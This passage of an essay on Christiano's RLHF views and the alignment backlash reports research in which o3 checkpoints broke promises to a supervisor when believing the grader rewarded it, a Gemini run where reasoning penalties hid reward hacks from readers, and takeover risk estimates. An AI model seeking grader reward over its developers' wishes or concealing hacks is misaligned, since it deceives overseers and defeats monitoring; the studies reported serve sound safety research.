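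In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) called the January post "thoughtful but unconvincing". He described most technical alignment as "market-supplied safety", meaning safety work that companies would pay for anyway because it helps them sell. He recommended working on what the market neglects, such as new institutions to govern technology.

This advice is easier to defend than the charge against Christiano. If the market reliably supplies techniques like RLHF, RLHF would have arrived without him, and he did little to speed up AI. Nielsen could reply that the market demanded RLHF only later and that Christiano had it ready early. But then the charge depends on how many weeks the early start sped up AI, which is the question in the dispute with Habryka, and Nielsen offers no estimate. Nielsen's argument about destructive power doesn't need an estimate, but the January post barely addresses that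 argument because Christiano was mainly concerned with AI that escapes control.

### Models that learn to please the grader

The January post had called for laboratory examples of the failures that might eventually be fatal, such as an AI that turns on its overseers to get more reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to providing one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

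The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developer wanted or what earned reward from its grader, the automated process that scored its work. Both motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things, so the researchers changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and a second set with the preferences swapped. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies a programming job in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must either keep that promise or break it to finish the job.

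The copies from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if they believed it wanted honesty. For copies from early in the run, the rates were 40% and 24%. In their tests of coding style, the researchers measured such differences in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader favours doing it, and $p_2$ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the grader favours the opposite. For the promises, $\Delta$ is 0.75 early in the run and 4.2 late, so the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at first and by about 68 later. The late model had broken the promise about as often before it read the fake documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. It largely stopped breaking the promise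 once it believed the grader cared about honesty.

The coding tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The method usually identified which party each version was trained to please, although in three of four tests the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

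The result counts against Christiano's guess that reinforcement learning is about as safe as imitation, but doesn't refute it. O3's graders were automated, so this wasn't strictly RLHF. His guess also concerned equally useful models, and the researchers didn't compare o3 with an equally capable model trained by imitation. The objection about hidden problems looks stronger than it did in 2023. A model that tracks its grader can pass alignment tests by detecting what they reward, and training it against bad behavior may only teach it what graders check. But the experiment is also a good example of the research Christiano hoped RLHF would make possible.

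A mistake at Google offers a looser parallel. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Google (2026) published in October, analyses a small training run in which the model's written reasoning was accidentally exposed to a penalty for reward hacking. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would think the problem was shrinking.

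Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode bears on RLHF only by analogy, since RLHF normally rewards the answer and not the reasoning. It also somewhat supports Christiano's reply that researchers can train a second model to detect what the first one hides. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

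### Christiano's view in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. He also advises the US government on AI, but recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI in that role.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that developers now train AI agents with reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". It had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and he thought recent incidents showed that the risk was more than theoretical. He had already written in the comments of January 2023 that AIs trained for reward would sometimes behave well until they could overpower their overseers, but he had since changed his view of how soon this would matter.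 He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the figures as a rough statement of his beliefs.

In November, Patel asked Christiano about the risk of an AI takeover (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Both estimates cover only one year, so they can't be compared with the total risk of 10–20% he gave in 2022.

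He told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hoped AIs would work out the rest. In 2023 he had likewise claimed only that improving RLHF gave a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman systems, which could then help with the harder problems. That plan requires AI to stay modestly superhuman for a while. But in his September statement he warned that algorithms could improve more in the six months after AI research is fully automated than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

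Christiano now wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano expects the security work to take at least some months and possibly a year. This fits his earlier argument against slowing AI by holding back RLHF, because he said then that extra time would be most valuable when dangerous systems were close. He admitted that few people share his view.

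## Whether the predicted backlash came

In December 2022, Christiano worried that companies would present inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, and that people frustrated with those chatbots would start to treat "alignment" as another word for inoffensiveness. He feared that their hostility would then weaken efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that people had confused alignment with inoffensiveness, but much less that the confusion had harmed work to prevent catastrophe.

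### How companies advertised alignment

Companies did sell alignment as a feature of their chatbots. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes Anthropic's marketing pages as full of references to its alignment work and calls "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty" Claude's biggest selling point. According to the essay, Meta presented alignment techniques as a way for open models to catch up with closed ones.

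The essay takes up Christiano's 2018 definition and argues that commercial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". It compares RLHF to the focus groups companies use to design products. To train Claude, Anthropic had an AI compare answers using questions such as which one *implies* that the AI wants only what is good for humanity. A chatbot can pass that test by sounding benevolent. The essay's author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT called her Mei Ling, Claude called her Mei Chen, and both made her shy, studious and diligent. Training had taught the chatbots to avoid slurs but had not removed the stereotype.

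This only partly supports Christiano's prediction. Nearly every customer wants helpfulness and honesty, so Anthropic was advertising more than inoffensiveness. The essay's author complained that alignment research neglected concrete harms, but didn't want ruder chatbots or an end to the research. That complaint fits Casper's rival account that hostility came mainly from the safety community's neglect of present problems.

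### "Alignment" as a word for censorship

Some of Christiano's first readers already understood "alignment" in the way he feared. One commenter wrote that it seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics", and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Christiano replied that most people working on alignment cared more about long-term risks. He thought the description was wrong even for the work on ChatGPT, where honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness.

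Another commenter wanted OpenAI to tell users prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters it had selected. Users could then direct their anger at OpenAI rather than at the idea of steering a model. The commenter feared that frustrated people might otherwise not even try to align their own models with themselves.

A third commenter thought the backlash had already begun, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 to retrain it on pictures with the sexual content filtered out. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the company had misunderstood its filter's scale and removed many pictures of people. According to the commenter, this pushed many users towards training their own models. The commenter knew of someone who had bought a machine for this purpose, with four A100s (expensive AI chips), and had heard rumours of a second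 machine. This is thin evidence, and it concerns anger at a company's choice of data rather than objections to alignment.

Readers of Scott Alexander's post that week were angrier about politics. One took some satisfaction in thinking that "the woke" could never use human-level AI, because they would have to lobotomise it first. Another joked that "don't offend leftists" was a terminal goal in the sense that it would eventually terminate your company. Christiano, who had seen some of these comments, thought people overstated the current censorship and were too pessimistic about its future.

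Six months later, a far more influential person, Marc Andreessen, made the same mistake at length in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen runs Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. He claimed that people who feared extinction had called their subject "AI safety", and that the newer term "AI alignment" belonged to people worried about hate speech and misinformation. He asked whose values AI was supposed to align with, and answered by drawing on the fights over social media, where he thought any system for restricting even terrible content had led officials and activists to demand more restrictions. He ended the section by telling readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

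Andreessen had the history wrong, since Christiano was using "alignment" for the technical problem in 2018 because he feared catastrophe. But Andreessen's view very closely matches the conflation Christiano predicted. That conflation also didn't require many actual cases of prim chatbots. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

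However, Andreessen dismissed the risk of extinction in a separate section, for reasons that don't depend on the conflation. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called predictions of doom untestable and compared the people who make them to an apocalypse cult. The toaster argument doesn't address Christiano's concern, which is about the behavior that training rewards and doesn't require a machine to be alive. Still, anyone who accepts Andreessen's argument will see no point in preventing an AI takeover, regardless of how rude chatbots are.

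Alan Jacobs, who published a copy of Andreessen's essay with critical notes, doubted that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes. He remarked that Eliezer Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". Andreessen had partly conceded this when he wrote that the original safety people were frustrated by the change in terminology and now promoted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism".

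In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto with a list of enemies. As quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the list included both "existential risk" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for content moderation. It also included sustainability, the precautionary principle and risk management. Each of these might slow technology down, so the list is better evidence of his dislike of restraint in general than of his views on chatbots.

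Elon Musk also resented the content rules, but he wanted protection against dangerous AI, which is the combination Christiano hoped for. Gordon reported that Musk had complained about "training A.I. to be woke" and was considering a "maximum truth-seeking" chatbot of his own. In March 2023, Musk had also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems.

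The confusion appears in how people who share open models use the word "alignment." The description of one "uncensored" model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, refers to "alignment / moralizing" as if they were one thing. But its author also wanted others to be able to add alignment "of any sort" separately. That is close to Christiano's picture of people choosing how their AI behaves, and it goes against the fear that frustrated users would give up on aligning models with themselves.

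Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that models that never refuse have since become easier to get and more popular. Their popularity shows that many people dislike refusals or have a use for answers that other chatbots won't give, but it isn't evidence of what those people think about research on keeping AI under control.

Other critics faulted the companies without mentioning alignment. *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024) summarizes its writers' report on free expression, which found that the use policies of six major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, fell short of United Nations standards. The writers expected the companies to face continued backlash. This kind of anger doesn't threaten alignment research, because it is rightly directed at the companies.

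### Gemini's pictures and the order on "woke AI"

The best-known failure of an AI meant to be inoffensive came in February 2024, when Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google called the results a mistake and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. By Christiano's definition this was a failure of alignment, since Google hadn't wanted such pictures. But it resulted from a content policy. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and Gemini did so even where that was historically inaccurate.

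An American executive order, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), later described what appears to be the same episode, in which a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order also cites a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. When President Trump signed the order in July 2025, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

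The order showed that frustration with chatbots had reached the top of the American government, but its practical effect was narrow. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and it advises the government to hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy. A developer may still build in a political judgment if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. Vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

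The order doesn't mention alignment research or the risk of losing control of AI. The only "existential threat" it describes is the one that diversity policies supposedly pose to reliable AI. Vendors who want federal contracts need more alignment in Christiano's sense, because the order calls for models that acknowledge uncertainty and put accuracy first. It also requires officials to allow for "technical limitations" in complying, which amounts to recognizing that developers can't yet control a model's behavior exactly.

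### The renamed safety institutes

Government bodies that test advanced models are a natural place to look for evidence of whether the backlash damaged efforts to prevent catastrophe. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

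Most of the people who objected were not worried about extinction. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted among those concerned Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The agency dropped the near-term work and kept the work on severe risks, the reverse of what Christiano feared. However, the announcement's examples all involve people misusing AI. It doesn't mention an AI that escapes its developers' control, the danger at the centre of his research.

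The American renaming is better evidence for his prediction, because the official behind it treated a body that tests dangerous capabilities as part of a system of censorship. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security".

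The center kept most of its work despite the criticism. The same statement directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The center is also supposed to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems, which requires some of the same skills as checking for hidden goals. FedScoop, a government technology news site, judged that the center's main role appeared more or less the same.

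This continuity disappointed some campaigners. In *Initiative #7* (2025), the conservative group MRC Free Speech America complained that the Trump administration had "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it. The group also counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety among 57 "censorship initiatives". That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump had already revoked it. This is the closest the evidence comes to Christiano's full prediction, since people who objected to censorship also opposed a measure against severe risks, and the measure was revoked. But the group's reasons for opposing the order were not necessarily Trump's reasons for revoking it.

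### Money, China and public opinion

Politicians and investors also had other reasons to resist AI regulation. One way to separate these from the backlash is to ask whether less restricted chatbots would have satisfied the opponents. Such chatbots would have met the demands of the order on "woke AI", which concern what models tell federal employees, but they wouldn't have satisfied most of the other opposition.

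Thierer, for example, testified to a US House committee in favour of a moratorium on AI regulation. He argued that the moratorium would give the market time to grow and help American companies compete with China, and that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already covered many harms. None of these arguments depends on how chatbots behave. Lutnick likewise promised in his statement to protect American companies from foreign regulation and to secure American dominance of international standards. Trump signed the order on "woke AI" alongside orders on exporting American AI and building data centers, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*.

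In Britain, Fortune (2025) reported the institute's new name alongside calls to be less risk-averse about AI, and Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Andreessen had a financial interest too. He accused supporters of regulation of being "bootleggers" who would profit from the rules they wanted, but an investor in AI can also profit from having no rules. These motives make it likely that much of the resistance would have appeared even if ChatGPT had been less restrictive from the start, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

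There is little sign of a broad public backlash against caution about AI. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People can want slower development because of their jobs or their electricity bills, so the finding doesn't show that they support alignment research. But it suggests that irritation with chatbots hasn't persuaded most Americans that AI needs fewer limits.

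Companies also found that they could relax some rules without abandoning alignment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from October 2026, describes OpenAI's revision of the document that sets out how its models should behave. The revision retired much of the detailed guidance on style and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm limits set by the company. Style matters less than erotica or politics, so this was only a modest loosening. But OpenAI was also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind its principles, and Christiano had joined its board the month before.

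### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict of 2026 over a company's restrictions was about military use of AI and had little to do with prim chatbots. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

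On its face, this was the kind of dispute over use policy that Christiano wanted people to keep separate from alignment. Anthropic was trying to limit what a customer did with its model, and the two sides would have disagreed just as much if the model had been perfectly aligned. A federal court in California also found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, which suggests that the government's hostility was directed at Anthropic's public stance.

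The appeals court's reasoning came closer to alignment itself. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A customer who distrusts an AI's designer has reason to worry if the AI faithfully serves that designer. The Pentagon would presumably prefer Christiano's 2018 wording, which refers to the AI's "operator", to his 2022 wording. Christiano had expected people to turn against alignment because they misunderstood it, but the Pentagon can understand it and still object because it disagrees about whose wishes the model should follow.
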